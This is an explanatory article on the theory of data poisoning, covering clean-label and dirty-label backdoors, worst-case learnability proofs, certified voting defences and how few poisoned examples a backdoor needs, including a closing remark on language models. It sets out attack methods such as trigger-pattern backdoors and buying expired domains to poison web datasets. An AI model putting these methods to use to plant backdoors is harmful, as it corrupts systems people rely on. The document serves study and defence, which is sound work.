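# The theory of data poisoning attacks and its assumptions about clean labels

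## What a poisoning attack is, and two meanings of "clean label"

In a data poisoning attack, someone corrupts part of the data that a model learns from, so that the trained model makes errors of the attacker's choosing. In an evasion attack, the attacker instead alters an input to a model that has already been trained. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mentions a case of poisoning outside the laboratory, in which a group of extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels under the tag "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search.

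Poisoning attacks are possible because people build training sets from data they have not checked. *SAGE* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web, by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to. That share is about 40,000 images. Theorists have tried to work out how much damage a given share of bad data can do, and their answers depend heavily on what they assume about labels.

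### Training sets, goals and powers

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives n examples, each a pair (x, y). The features x are a list of p numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the label y names the example's class. The algorithm picks a function that fits the pairs well from a family called the hypothesis class, usually by minimising the average loss, which measures how much the function's predictions disagree with the labels. The standard theory assumes that the training pairs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and that new pairs will come from the same one, an assumption that a poisoner violates.

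The poison fraction ε is the share of training examples that the attacker controls, but its exact definition varies between papers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) adds εn poisoned points to n clean ones, so when ε is 3%, 2.9% of the final set is poisoned. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) defines ε as a fraction of the full training set. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) defines it as a fraction of one of two equally large classes, so 10% there means 5% of all the data.

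Poisoning attacks have different goals. An indiscriminate attack aims to raise the model's error on ordinary inputs. Koh and colleagues raised the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron e-mail collection from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data. An instance-targeted attack aims to cause an error on one test input that the attacker knows in advance, and it may barely change the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack creates behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image. In the linear models of later sections, the trigger is a vector αv, where v is a unit vector and α is the trigger's strength.

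A backdoor calls for two measurements. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. For the attack success rate, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, give the formula

Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

where f is the trained model and T adds the trigger. The condition after the bar excludes inputs that belong to the target class already, since the model would assign most of those to the target anyway. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) notes a convention in the literature: researchers usually aim attacks without a trigger at single images and backdoors at whole classes, so the success rates of the two do not measure the same thing. A backdoor also demands more of the attacker at the end. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out, someone has to plant the trigger in the input at test time, whereas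 an instance-targeted attacker can leave the test input untouched.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the training set. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021), the attacker may only add examples, so every honest example stays in place. Mahloujifar and co-authors have studied attackers who replace examples, which gives them more power because they also remove honest examples. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who can only change labels. The paper proves that even for this attacker, computing how well a dataset withstands the attack is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case.

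Attackers also differ in what they know. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, uses the common division into white-box attackers, who know the model and its training data completely, black-box attackers, who have no direct access to either, and grey-box attackers, who fall in between. Cinà and colleagues also ask whether the attacker knows the test inputs in advance, which some attacks require but earlier work had mostly left implicit. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that existing attacks built from the training data alone, without access to the model, are weak and often fail against deep networks.

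Theorists tend to assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Koh and colleagues let their attacker see the clean training set, the test set and the defender's training procedure, reasoning that a defence ought to hold even against someone so well informed. This assumption suits a proof that a learner is safe, because a learner that withstands an all-knowing attacker also withstands every weaker one. It is less suited to a proof that a learner is vulnerable, since an attack that requires full knowledge may be beyond a real attacker.

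### The same backdoor with wrong labels and with right ones

Suppose a training set consists of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and an attacker wants the trained model to output "bird" for every picture with a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels in its corner.

The direct method, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is to take a photograph of a horse, paste the pattern into the corner and label it "bird". The attacker does the same with some other pictures that don't show birds. The pattern is the only thing in these images that goes with the label, so the model learns to connect the two. A poisoning attack in which the attacker also changes labels is called a dirty-label attack. Its weakness is that a person who looks at the horse will see that the label is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 images in this way, trained a separate classifier on 1,024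 images they trusted, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst included about 20 of the poisoned images.

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example carries the label that a correct annotator would give it. The attacker starts with a photograph of a real bird, pastes in the pattern and leaves the label unchanged. This simple version fails because the model can recognise the bird from the rest of the picture and so learns little from the pattern. Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the bird harder to recognise before adding the pattern. In one variant they used a generative model, a network that produces images, to blend the bird slightly towards another class. In the other they added a small disturbance computed to mislead a classifier. A person still sees a bird, but the pattern becomes easier for the model to learn. *Clean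 Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) applies a similar method to systems that interpret speech, combining the trigger with an adversarial disturbance when the original label has to stay.

Authors mean different things by a correct label. *SAGE* requires that the attacker leave the original label unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues require that the example look correctly labelled to a human, and Blum and colleagues require that the label agree with the true function behind the data. An example can pass one of these tests and fail another. As Tsipras and colleagues allowed larger changes to their images, the results went from slightly altered to visibly wrong, and an honest annotator would no longer choose the original label for the most altered ones. Older papers use other names for the same family of attacks, including "defensible", "plausible" and "visually indistinguishable".

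### Labels before the attack

Writers on poisoning also call the uncorrupted part of the training set the "clean data", so "an assumption about clean labels" can have a different meaning, referring to the labels those examples had before anyone tampered with them. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025), for example, assumes that labels are statistically independent of features before poisoning. Under this label-independence assumption, P(y | x) = P(y), so knowing the input does not change the probability of each label.

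The clean-label restriction limits what an attacker may do, while label independence describes the data before any attack. Neither implies the other, and the two papers just named differ on both. Blum and colleagues assume that the features determine every label and that the attacker cannot mislabel an example. Granziol and Flynn assume that the labels are unrelated to the features and that the attacker flips them, so theirs is a dirty-label attack on label-independent data.

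Models of the clean data differ in how much information the features carry about the labels. For an intermediate case, Flynn and colleagues use two Gaussian clouds of points, one for each label, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C. Where the clouds overlap, a point could have come from either. If each cloud has variance one in every direction, the best classifier is right with probability Φ(‖μ‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖μ‖ is the length of μ. A length of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

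| Information about labels in the features | Model of the clean data | Best possible clean accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Labels independent of features, two equally common classes | 50% | Granziol and Flynn |
| Some | Two overlapping Gaussian clouds | Between 50% and 100% | Flynn and colleagues |
| All | Realisable setting: some function in the hypothesis class gives every label correctly | 100% | Blum and colleagues |

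The realisable setting places a condition on the hypothesis class as well as on the data. Features can determine labels almost completely even when no linear function captures the relationship. People read the handwritten digits in MNIST with little trouble, yet the linear classifier that Granziol and Flynn trained on unpoisoned MNIST images reached only 88% accuracy on new ones.

A model's position on this scale also determines what "correctly labelled" can mean. In the realisable setting, each input has one right label. Blum and colleagues restrict themselves to that setting because "it is unclear how to best define 'clean-label' in the agnostic case", where no hypothesis need fit every example. If the classes form overlapping clouds, one could call the more probable label correct, or accept any label that honest sampling might have produced. The second rule leaves the attacker more room.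 If labels are independent of the inputs, an annotator could only guess at random, so a ban on wrong labels would exclude nothing.

A short calculation makes the last point exact for linear models. Flynn and colleagues use losses that depend on an example only through the product z = yx, where the label y is +1 or −1. For clean examples, z is centred at μ. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker takes an example with label −1, whose features are centred at −μ, adds the trigger αv and flips the label to +1, which centres z at αv − μ. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the same trigger to an example with label +1 and keeps the label, which centres z at αv + μ. The two kinds of poison are therefore 2μ apart, the same distance as between the classes. Under label independence, μ is zero and the two coincide. A learner that depends only on these products then responds to both attacks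 in the same way, so any formula for its behaviour under that assumption gives the same result for both.

### Ridge regression and the proportional regime

The learner in most of the exact calculations is ridge regression. It gives each feature a weight, collects the weights in a vector β and predicts the label from the sign of βᵀx. To find the weights it minimises the average of (y − βᵀx)² over the training examples plus a penalty λ‖β‖², which discourages large weights. Write X for the table of features, with p rows and one column for each example, and y for the list of n labels. The solution is

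β̂ = (1/n) · ((1/n) XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Xy,

where I is the identity matrix. Most learners have no such closed form. Here, the poisoned model comes from the same expression with the poisoned features and labels in place of X and y, so the effect of the attack is a matter of algebra.

A case with one feature shows why a small amount of poison can have a large effect. Let the feature be zero in all clean inputs and α in the poisoned ones, which all carry the label +1. The formula reduces to β̂ = εα/(εα² + λ), and the model's output on a triggered input is εα²/(εα² + λ). With 1% of poison and λ = 0.01, a trigger of strength 1 yields an output of 0.5 and a trigger of strength 3 an output of 0.9, close to the label 1 that the attacker supplied. In this toy case, tripling the trigger's strength has the same effect on the output as using nine times as much poison. The effect is this large because no clean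 example uses the feature. If the feature varies among clean inputs with variance one, independently of the label, that variance is added to the denominator and the output of 0.9 falls to about 0.08.

Real problems have many features, and the ratio of features (p) to examples (n) matters. Classical statistics holds p fixed while n grows, so the estimated weights converge to their ideal values. In the proportional regime, p and n grow together and p/n tends to a constant κ. At κ = 0.5 there are two examples per weight however large the dataset becomes, so the weights stay noisy. Quantities that combine very many weights, such as attack success, still converge to fixed values, which the exact formulas give. Flynn and colleagues trace one effect of poisoning to a noise floor proportional to κ, which becomes negligible when n is much larger than p. Some datasets are close to the classical case,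 such as MNIST, for which Granziol and Flynn put p/n at about 0.013.

### What a guarantee, a bound, a formula and an experiment can establish

A worst-case guarantee holds for every distribution of the data within a stated setting. Many such guarantees depend on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. Thresholds on a line, which label everything to the right of a cut-off as positive, have a VC dimension of 1, because they can label a single point either way but cannot make the left of two points positive and the right one negative. Intervals on the line have a VC dimension of 2. In the realisable setting, where some hypothesis in the class labels every example correctly, a learner that fits all m training examples has an error rate of at most roughly the VC dimension divided by m, up to logarithmic factors.

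Blum and colleagues observe that this bound still holds under a clean-label attack in which the attacker only adds examples. Any hypothesis that fits both the clean and poisoned examples also fits the m clean ones, and the bound covers every hypothesis that fits those. An indiscriminate attack therefore gains almost nothing. But the bound limits only the overall error, not which instances are misclassified, and an instance-targeted attacker cares only about the error on particular instances. Worst-case proofs that no algorithm can learn safely in this sense are also limited, because they may rest on one contrived distribution and they give no estimate of the danger on ordinary data.

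A risk bound is an inequality for the expected error of a poisoned model, in terms of quantities such as the poison fraction and the sample size. It can cover a wide range of data and learners, but it doesn't give the actual error for any of them. A theorem that puts the attacker's failure rate below 5% shows that the attack works, but a bound of 140% is uninformative because no failure rate can exceed 100%, and the attack may still work well.

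An exact characterisation is a formula for the value itself in some limit, usually the proportional regime. It can reveal behaviour that a one-sided bound would miss. For example, Flynn and colleagues found that attack success rises and then falls as the training trigger gets stronger. However, the formula is known to be exact only for the stated model. If the distribution of the features, the learner or the relation between features and labels changes, the formula needs a new derivation or at least a test.

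Experiments can test attacks on real images and text, and on networks that no formula covers. A successful attack proves that the attack is possible under the conditions tested, but a failed one proves much less, because a different attack might succeed. Koh and colleagues found that defences that remove suspicious examples before training stopped every existing attack they tried. They then designed three attacks to evade those defences, and adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

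## Worst-case proofs when every poisoned example is correctly labelled

Learning theorists studied corrupted training sets decades before clean-label attacks, and in their early models the labels could be false. In the malicious-noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, an adversary supplies each training example with probability ε, choosing both its features and its label, and the other examples are uncorrupted. In the nasty-noise model, which Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which fraction ε of it to overwrite. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, liken the first adversary to a poisoner who can only add examples, and the second to one who can also remove them. Both adversaries are indiscriminate, meaning that they try to raise the learner's overall error rather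 than its error on a particular test example.

### The attackable rate

Blum and colleagues changed both the goal and the means of the attack. In their realisable setting, the learner starts with m honest examples labelled by a true function h*. The attacker knows h*, the honest examples and the test input x, and may add any finite number of correctly labelled examples. The learner trains on the mixture without knowing which examples are honest or which input the attacker is targeting, then predicts the label of x.

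A test input is attackable if some addition of this kind makes the learner mislabel it. For a deterministic learner A and honest examples S, the attackable rate is

atk(S) = Pr[ A(S ∪ T)(x) ≠ h*(x) for some finite set T with labels from h* ],

where the probability is over a fresh test input x. The attacker may choose a different T for each x, so the attackable rate can be far higher than the error rate of any one poisoned model.

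Intervals on the line from 0 to 1 show how far apart the ordinary error rate and the attackable rate can be. Each hypothesis labels the inside of an interval positive and the rest negative, and the true function is negative everywhere. One learner always picks the longest interval containing no negative example. Its error rate is small, because many random examples leave only short gaps. To attack a chosen point, the attacker adds true negatives in all the other gaps until the gap around that point is the longest. This works for every point outside the training set, so the attackable rate is 100%. A different learner, which picks the shortest interval covering the positive examples, has an attackable rate equal to its ordinary error, about 1/m up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples. Both learners fit the data perfectly and differ only in how they label points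 that the data don't determine.

Blum and colleagues call a hypothesis class robustly learnable if some learner, given enough honest examples, can bring the attackable rate below any chosen level a with any chosen confidence 1 − δ. The number of examples needed must not depend on h* or on the distribution of the inputs. This condition is at least as strict as ordinary learnability, because the attacker can always add nothing, and then the attackable inputs are those the learner gets wrong anyway.

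### Thresholds: true examples can only help

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true function labels everything from 0.3 upwards positive. A cautious learner predicts "positive" only for inputs that must be positive given the data, which are those at or above the smallest positive example. If that example is at 0.34, the learner errs only between 0.3 and 0.34.

If the attacker adds true negatives, which all lie below 0.3, or positives above 0.34, nothing changes, because the learner already classifies them correctly. Adding a positive between 0.3 and 0.34, say at 0.31, lowers the learner's cut-off to 0.31 and corrects most of its mistakes. No addition creates a new mistake, so the attackable rate equals the ordinary error rate, however many examples the attacker adds. That rate exceeds a only if all m honest examples fall outside a stretch of probability a just above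 the true cut-off, which happens with probability at most (1 − a)^m. About 300 honest examples therefore keep the attackable rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

One false label can undo this. If the attacker could place a "positive" at 0.05, the same rule would label everything from 0.05 upwards positive and mislabel a quarter of all inputs.

Blum and colleagues extend the argument to every class closed under intersection, where the overlap of any two hypotheses' positive regions is itself the positive region of a hypothesis in the class. Axis-parallel rectangles are an example. The learner predicts "positive" only where every hypothesis that fits the data does. Adding correctly labelled examples can only enlarge that region, which always stays within the true positive region. The table gives their results for these and other classes.

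| Hypothesis class | Robustly learnable? | Honest examples needed for attackable rate a |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension 1 | Yes | 2 ln(1/δ)/a suffice |
| Closed under intersection, VC dimension d | Yes | (21d + 16 ln(3/δ))/a suffice |
| Unions of at most k intervals | Yes | Of order (k log(1/a) + log(1/δ))/a suffice |
| Linear separators with two or more features, no margin | No | No number suffices |
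| Linear separators with p features and margin γ | Yes | (2/γ)^p · (p ln(2/γ) + ln(1/δ))/a suffice; the number must grow exponentially with p |

Some hypothesis classes are safe with any learner that fits the data. The attacker can change such a learner's predictions only at inputs where the hypotheses that fit the honest data disagree. For thresholds, those inputs lie between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one, and this gap shrinks as the honest data grow. For intervals, the region of disagreement can cover almost every input, and safety then depends on which learner is used.

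Blum and colleagues also found that if a deterministic learner is robust, meaning that its attackable rate tends to zero for every h* and every distribution, then that rate falls at least as fast as a constant divided by m. The proof relies on the fact that an extra honest example never makes a new point attackable, because the attacker could have added that example anyway. Many standard learners that fit the data have a worst-case error rate with an extra factor of log m, so they are not robust.

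### Linear separators: how true examples mislead

Linear separators in the plane label one side of a straight line positive and the other side negative. Their VC dimension is 3, so they are easy to learn without an attacker, yet Blum and colleagues proved that no learner is robust for them. The proof uses two situations that produce the same poisoned training set.

In the first situation, the true function labels a point positive if its height is at least −0.1 and negative otherwise. Inputs occur at (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and all three are positive. The honest sample happens to miss (0, 0), the test input. The attacker adds (−1, −1) and (1, −1), both correctly labelled negative because they lie below −0.1.

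The second situation reverses the first. The true function labels only points at height 0.1 or above positive, and inputs occur at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, −1), all negative. The honest sample again misses (0, 0), and the attacker adds (−1, 1) and (1, 1), both with their true label, positive.

In both situations the learner receives two positives above and two negatives below, so it must give the same answer at (0, 0). But the right answer is "positive" in the first situation and "negative" in the second. A better algorithm or more computing power would not help, because the learner cannot tell from the data which situation it is in.

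With three possible inputs, a slightly larger sample would include (0, 0) and end the attack. The full proof therefore places 2m possible inputs on a curved chain that bends away from the true boundary, with each step's angle seven times the previous one. A sample of m examples misses at least half of these inputs. Each missed point has a line through it that reflects every sampled point to the far side of the boundary, where the opposite label is correct. The attacker adds these reflections, so the training set contains two matching arcs with the test point on the axis between them. For every learner and every m, some linear function and distribution give an average attackable rate of at least 1/64. Changing one parameter in the proof raises this bound to nearly 1/4.

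Here, as in all the impossibility proofs by Blum and colleagues, the attacker adds only as many examples as the learner already had. Blum and colleagues conjecture that adding more would give the attacker no essential advantage. Even so, poison makes up half of the final training set, compared with 1% or 3% in typical experiments.

The mirror construction needs inputs extremely close to the boundary. A robust learner exists if the data have margin γ, meaning that the unpoisoned inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and are all at least γ/2 from the boundary. The learner covers the space with cells so small that all unpoisoned examples in a cell share a label, and gives each test input the label of an example from its cell. This can require up to (2/γ)^p cells for p features, which is more than a trillion when γ = 1/8 and p = 10. For two features, Blum and colleagues have a much more efficient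 method, a binary search for the direction of the boundary, in which correctly labelled poisoned examples can change only how long the search continues.

They also proved that the number of honest examples any learner needs in the worst case grows at least exponentially with the number of features. With a margin of 1/8 and p > 256 features, it is at least e^((p−1)/128)/(192a), where a is the attackable rate. For an attackable rate of 1%, this comes to about 1,300 examples with 1,000 features and 7.8 billion with 3,000. Without an attacker, about 300,000 examples would be enough to give a support vector machine an expected error of 1% with 3,000 features.

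The support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, is among the best ordinary learners of linear separators, but this attacker can make it fail by adding one example. In Blum and colleagues' construction, most of the honest examples sit at a single negative point, and the rest are positives scattered over half a sphere. In high dimensions, a new positive input is far from all the positives in the training set. The attacker adds a correctly labelled negative just across the true boundary from this input, closer to it than any positive example. The machine then learns a tilted boundary and labels the input negative.

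### Attackers with a budget and arbitrary labels

No learner can succeed against an attacker who may use false labels unless the attacker's budget is limited. Suppose the honest examples are all positive and the attacker adds a copy of each with the label "negative". If the honest examples had all been negative, the attacker could have produced the same training set by adding positive copies. At every test input, a deterministic learner is wrong in one of the two cases, so its attackable rate is 50% or more in at least one of them. This argument applies even to thresholds, which are perfectly safe from correctly labelled poison, because placing the cut-off at one end of the line or beyond the other makes every label positive or every label negative.

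When the attacker can add only a limited number of examples, requiring their labels to be correct gives little extra protection in the worst case. Blum and colleagues studied an attacker who may add at most t examples. Their learner splits the data at random into 10t + 1 blocks, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. The poison can reach at most t blocks, so the vote is wrong only if at least 4t + 1 classifiers trained on untouched blocks are wrong, which is rare if each block is large enough. For VC dimension d and attackable rate a, dt/a honest examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and some classes need that many even when all the poison is correctly labelled. The guarantee does not depend on the labels being correct, so it holds equally well against false ones. Blum and colleagues conclude that clean labels do not make the problem fundamentally easier across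 classes of a given VC dimension, though they may help for a particular class or algorithm.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied the same question at the same time, with attackers who may replace, relabel, add or remove examples. They found that if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set size m, for example as √m, every class that is learnable without an attacker stays learnable. The learner may have to return a function from outside the class, such as a majority vote. If the budget is a fixed share of the training set, this fails in general, and for linear separators the attacker can drive the expected error towards 100%. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and boundaries through its centre, a budget proportional to m/√p, where p is the number of features, is enough to prevent learning, so the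 attacker needs a smaller share as features are added. In their experiments on real data, more accurate models, such as convolutional networks, tended to be easier to attack, and Gao and colleagues suggest this may be because they memorise the training data.

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, determined how much error an attacker can cause by poisoning a fixed share of the training examples. The attacker sees the test input, then replaces a share ε of the examples with any others. In the realisable setting, the lowest error a learner can achieve is of order dε. This gives no protection when d is large compared with 1/ε, which is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found.

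If an attacker replaces 100 of the 100,000 examples used to train a linear separator in the plane, then d = 3 and ε = 0.1%. Hanneke and colleagues' learner splits the data into 700 groups of about 143, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. With a suitable training method, each classifier has an expected error of at most 3/144, or 2.1%, on clean data. The attacker can reach at most 100 groups, so the vote is wrong only if at least 250 of the other classifiers are already wrong, which can happen for at most 5.8% of test inputs. The general upper bound, 42dε, has looser constants and gives 12.6%. There is also a lower bound. For every class with at least three hypotheses, there is a distribution on which every learner has an error of at least dε/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, which is 0.009% in this example. The constants 42 and 1/32 differ by a factor of more than 1,300, so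 the bounds establish how the error grows with d and ε but not how large it is. Collecting more data doesn't lower either bound if the attacker's share stays the same.

The lower bound uses d points that the class can label in every possible way. Each has probability ε/2, except for one common point that has the remaining probability. A rare point appears about εn/2 times in the training set, which is within the attacker's budget, and its label can't be inferred from the labels of the other points. In Hanneke and colleagues' proof, the attacker relabels every copy of the rare point. Replacing each copy with a correctly labelled copy of the common point would work equally well, because the learner would have no evidence about the rare point and could only guess its label. Banning false labels therefore does little against an attacker who can remove honest examples, and the safety of thresholds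 in Blum and colleagues' game depends on the honest data staying in place.

In the agnostic setting, the standard goal is an error close to OPT, the error of the best hypothesis in the class. Hanneke and colleagues' voting method achieves an error of a constant times OPT plus a term of order dε. They proved that for deterministic learners the constant must be at least 2, even when there are only two hypotheses.

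Suppose one input occurs over and over, and carries the label 1 with probability q. A sensible learner answers 0 when q is 0 and 1 when q is 1, so for some q in between it gives each answer on half of all samples. At that q, changing a small multiple of √n labels is almost always enough to produce either answer. The attacker, who knows the test label, can therefore cause an error nearly every time, while always answering with the more likely label would be wrong at most half the time. Honest sampling could have produced each changed label, so a clean-label rule that accepts all such labels would not exclude the attack.

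### Predictions that come with a guarantee

The vote counts in a voting learner show how secure each prediction is. If 500 of 700 groups vote "positive" and 200 vote "negative", an attacker who changes 149 examples cannot overturn the result. This certifies that the prediction is stable but not that it is correct, since a learner that always predicts "negative" regardless of its data is also perfectly stable.

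Balcan and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee. Their robustly reliable learner outputs a label and a level, and the label is certain to be correct if the true function belongs to the class and the attacker has corrupted no more of the training set than that level. For each possible label of the test input, the learner finds the hypothesis that gives the input that label and makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. It outputs the label whose hypothesis makes fewer mistakes, and the guarantee holds for a number of corrupted examples up to the larger mistake count minus one. If the two counts are equal, the learner abstains.

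Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. The best hypothesis that labels the input positive makes 2 mistakes on them, and the best one that labels it negative makes 80. The learner answers "positive", with a guarantee against 79 corrupted examples. If the attacker corrupted at most 79, the true function disagrees with at most 79 of the training examples. Every hypothesis that labels the input negative disagrees with at least 80, so the true function labels it positive. An attacker can still shrink the guarantee or force the learner to abstain, but cannot cause a wrong answer if the number of corrupted examples is within the guarantee.

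Balcan and colleagues showed that no learner can give such guarantees for more inputs. When a share ε of the training data is corrupted, the guarantees cover the inputs on which the true function agrees with every hypothesis that differs from it on at most 2ε of the honest training examples. The proof of optimality again uses two situations with the same data. If some hypothesis differs from the true function on 2ε of the examples and also at the test input, the attacker relabels half of those examples to match that hypothesis. The resulting data disagree with both functions on the same number of examples, so either could be the true one. This attack requires false labels, whereas the mirror attack in the plane created the same ambiguity with correct ones.

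The share of inputs the guarantee covers depends on the number of features. For linear separators and inputs spread evenly over a ball with nine features, Balcan and colleagues calculate that the learner can guarantee its predictions on more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the data is poisoned and the sample is large. With 100 features, the same formula gives 34%. They also extend the method to the agnostic setting with a weaker guarantee, under which the attacker can cause a confident mistake only on an input that every low-error hypothesis also gets wrong.

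*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies an attacker who can change only labels. It defines a dataset's robustness, for a test point and a label the attacker wants, as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training data and gives the point that label. This equals the smallest number of mistakes a linear classifier can make on the original data while giving the point that label, which Balcan and colleagues' learner also has to compute for each label. The proof that computing this number is NP-complete therefore applies to their guarantees too. Balcan and colleagues avoid the problem in general by assuming access to a routine that finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. For linear separators, they have a fast algorithm that doesn't need this routine, but it requires a well-behaved distribution of inputs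 and an attacker who cannot choose which honest examples to overwrite.

The hardness proof turns a network into a dataset. Each node becomes a negative example, and each link becomes a positive example that shares features with the two nodes it connects. To give the test point the label he wants, the attacker must flip, for every link, the label of at least one of its nodes or of the link itself. Flipping links instead of nodes never reduces the total number of flips. Finding the smallest attack therefore means finding the smallest set of nodes that touches every link, a standard hard problem called minimum vertex cover. In practice, the paper's tool computes upper and lower bounds on the size of the smallest attack. For the lower bound, it splits the dataset into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results.

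On a collection of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, the tool found a "0" that some linear classifier would read as a "4" after two label changes. This does not prove that two changes would fool a real system, because the definition requires only that such a classifier exist, not that training would select it. Outside security, someone who wants to contest a model's decision can look for the smallest set of labels whose change would have reversed it and check whether those labels are correct.

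In the realisable setting, an attacker who can change only labels cannot carry out a clean-label attack, because every change makes a correct label wrong.

### When no hypothesis fits the true labels

Blum and colleagues can allow an unlimited number of poisoned examples because correctly labelled examples are always consistent with the true function. This argument requires each input to have one correct label and the hypothesis class to contain the function that assigns those labels. If the class doesn't contain that function, a large number of correctly labelled examples can make a learner fail, even when the hypotheses are thresholds.

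Suppose the correct label is positive from 0.3 to 0.9 and negative elsewhere, with 1,000 honest examples spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best threshold labels everything above 0.3 positive and makes 100 mistakes, all above 0.9. A threshold that labels everything negative makes 600. The attacker then adds 501 examples at 0.95 with the true label "negative". The threshold at 0.3 now makes 601 mistakes, so a learner that minimises its mistakes switches to labelling everything negative, and its error on ordinary inputs rises from 10% to 60%. This indiscriminate attack uses only correct labels, but does damage that would be impossible in the realisable setting.

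A larger hypothesis class can restore the missing condition, but it tends to allow more disagreement between hypotheses that fit the same data, and its higher VC dimension d raises the error, which is of order dε. Neural networks can fit nearly any set of training labels, and the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues that prompted Blum and colleagues' work found them vulnerable to correctly labelled poison aimed at single images. Enlarging the class doesn't help if the same features can come with either label, as they can in overlapping Gaussian clouds or under label independence.

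## When a backdoor can exist, and how few examples it takes

Hypotheses that fit the same training data can classify other inputs differently, and a backdoor exploits this difference. A backdoor can exist only if the learner's hypothesis class contains a function that classifies ordinary inputs correctly but assigns inputs containing the trigger to the target class. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) used this requirement to define a measure of a learning problem's vulnerability to backdoors.

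The theorems apply to the realisable setting with two classes, where h* is again the true function. A trigger can be any change to an input that preserves its true label. The attacker draws random examples from outside the target class, adds the trigger and gives them the target label, so the theorems cover only dirty-label attacks. The learner uses empirical risk minimisation, which means it may return any hypothesis that makes the fewest mistakes on the combined training set.

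### Memorisation capacity

A hypothesis class can memorise k sets on top of h* if there are k non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some hypothesis ĥ in the class meets two conditions:

ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and Pr[ĥ(x) = h*(x)] = 1 for a random clean input x.

The memorisation capacity is the largest such k. It measures how many arbitrary extra rules a hypothesis can follow without changing its predictions on clean data. It never exceeds the VC dimension, because one point from each of the k sets gives k points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way.

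Applying a trigger to every input outside the target class produces a set of triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum proved that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the hypothesis class can memorise at least one such set. If the hypothesis class has a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

Linear separators have spare capacity when the clean data leave some directions unused. Suppose inputs have p features but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of s dimensions. A weight on a direction at right angles to the subspace has no effect on clean inputs, so the learner can set it to anything, and a vector in that direction works as a trigger. The spare capacity is at least p − s. If 20 of 100 features are zero in every clean example, it is at least 20.

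Separators through the origin have zero capacity when the clean data fill a solid convex region around it, because any separator that agrees with h* almost everywhere in the region must be h* itself. For other classes of functions, capacity can remain even when the data fill the space. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch label up to d times, while the true function switches only s times. A hypothesis can use two spare switches to mislabel a single point, which a random input almost never hits. The capacity is therefore at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, but an attacker could exploit it only with a trigger that moves many different inputs to the same point.

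In the impossibility theorem, an attack succeeds only if some hypothesis fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly and the attack works however many clean examples the learner has. A backdoor that slightly lowers clean accuracy can therefore exist even when the capacity is zero. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the right half is positive, and the hypotheses are straight lines through the centre. The attacker moves some negative points 100 units upwards, parallel to the true boundary, and labels them positive. No line fits every clean and poisoned example, but a line tilted by 0.01 radians puts all the moved points on the positive side and mislabels only 0.3% of the disc. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, the true line makes more mistakes than this one, so the learner picks a tilted line and the backdoor works on nearly every triggered input.

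### How many poisoned examples are enough

When the capacity is at least one, the number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum prove sufficient is of order

(d + log(1/δ))/b,

where d is the VC dimension, b is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. This is the ordinary sample-size formula for learning in the realisable setting. The learner fits all the poisoned examples, so the theory that normally guarantees accuracy on new inputs now guarantees that the backdoor works on new triggered inputs.

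The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. For linear separators with 100 features, d is 101, and a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence requires about 2,100 poisoned examples, up to a constant the theorem does not specify. That is about 2% of a training set of 100,000 and 0.02% of one of 10 million. In experiments on language models, the number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant as the training set grew.

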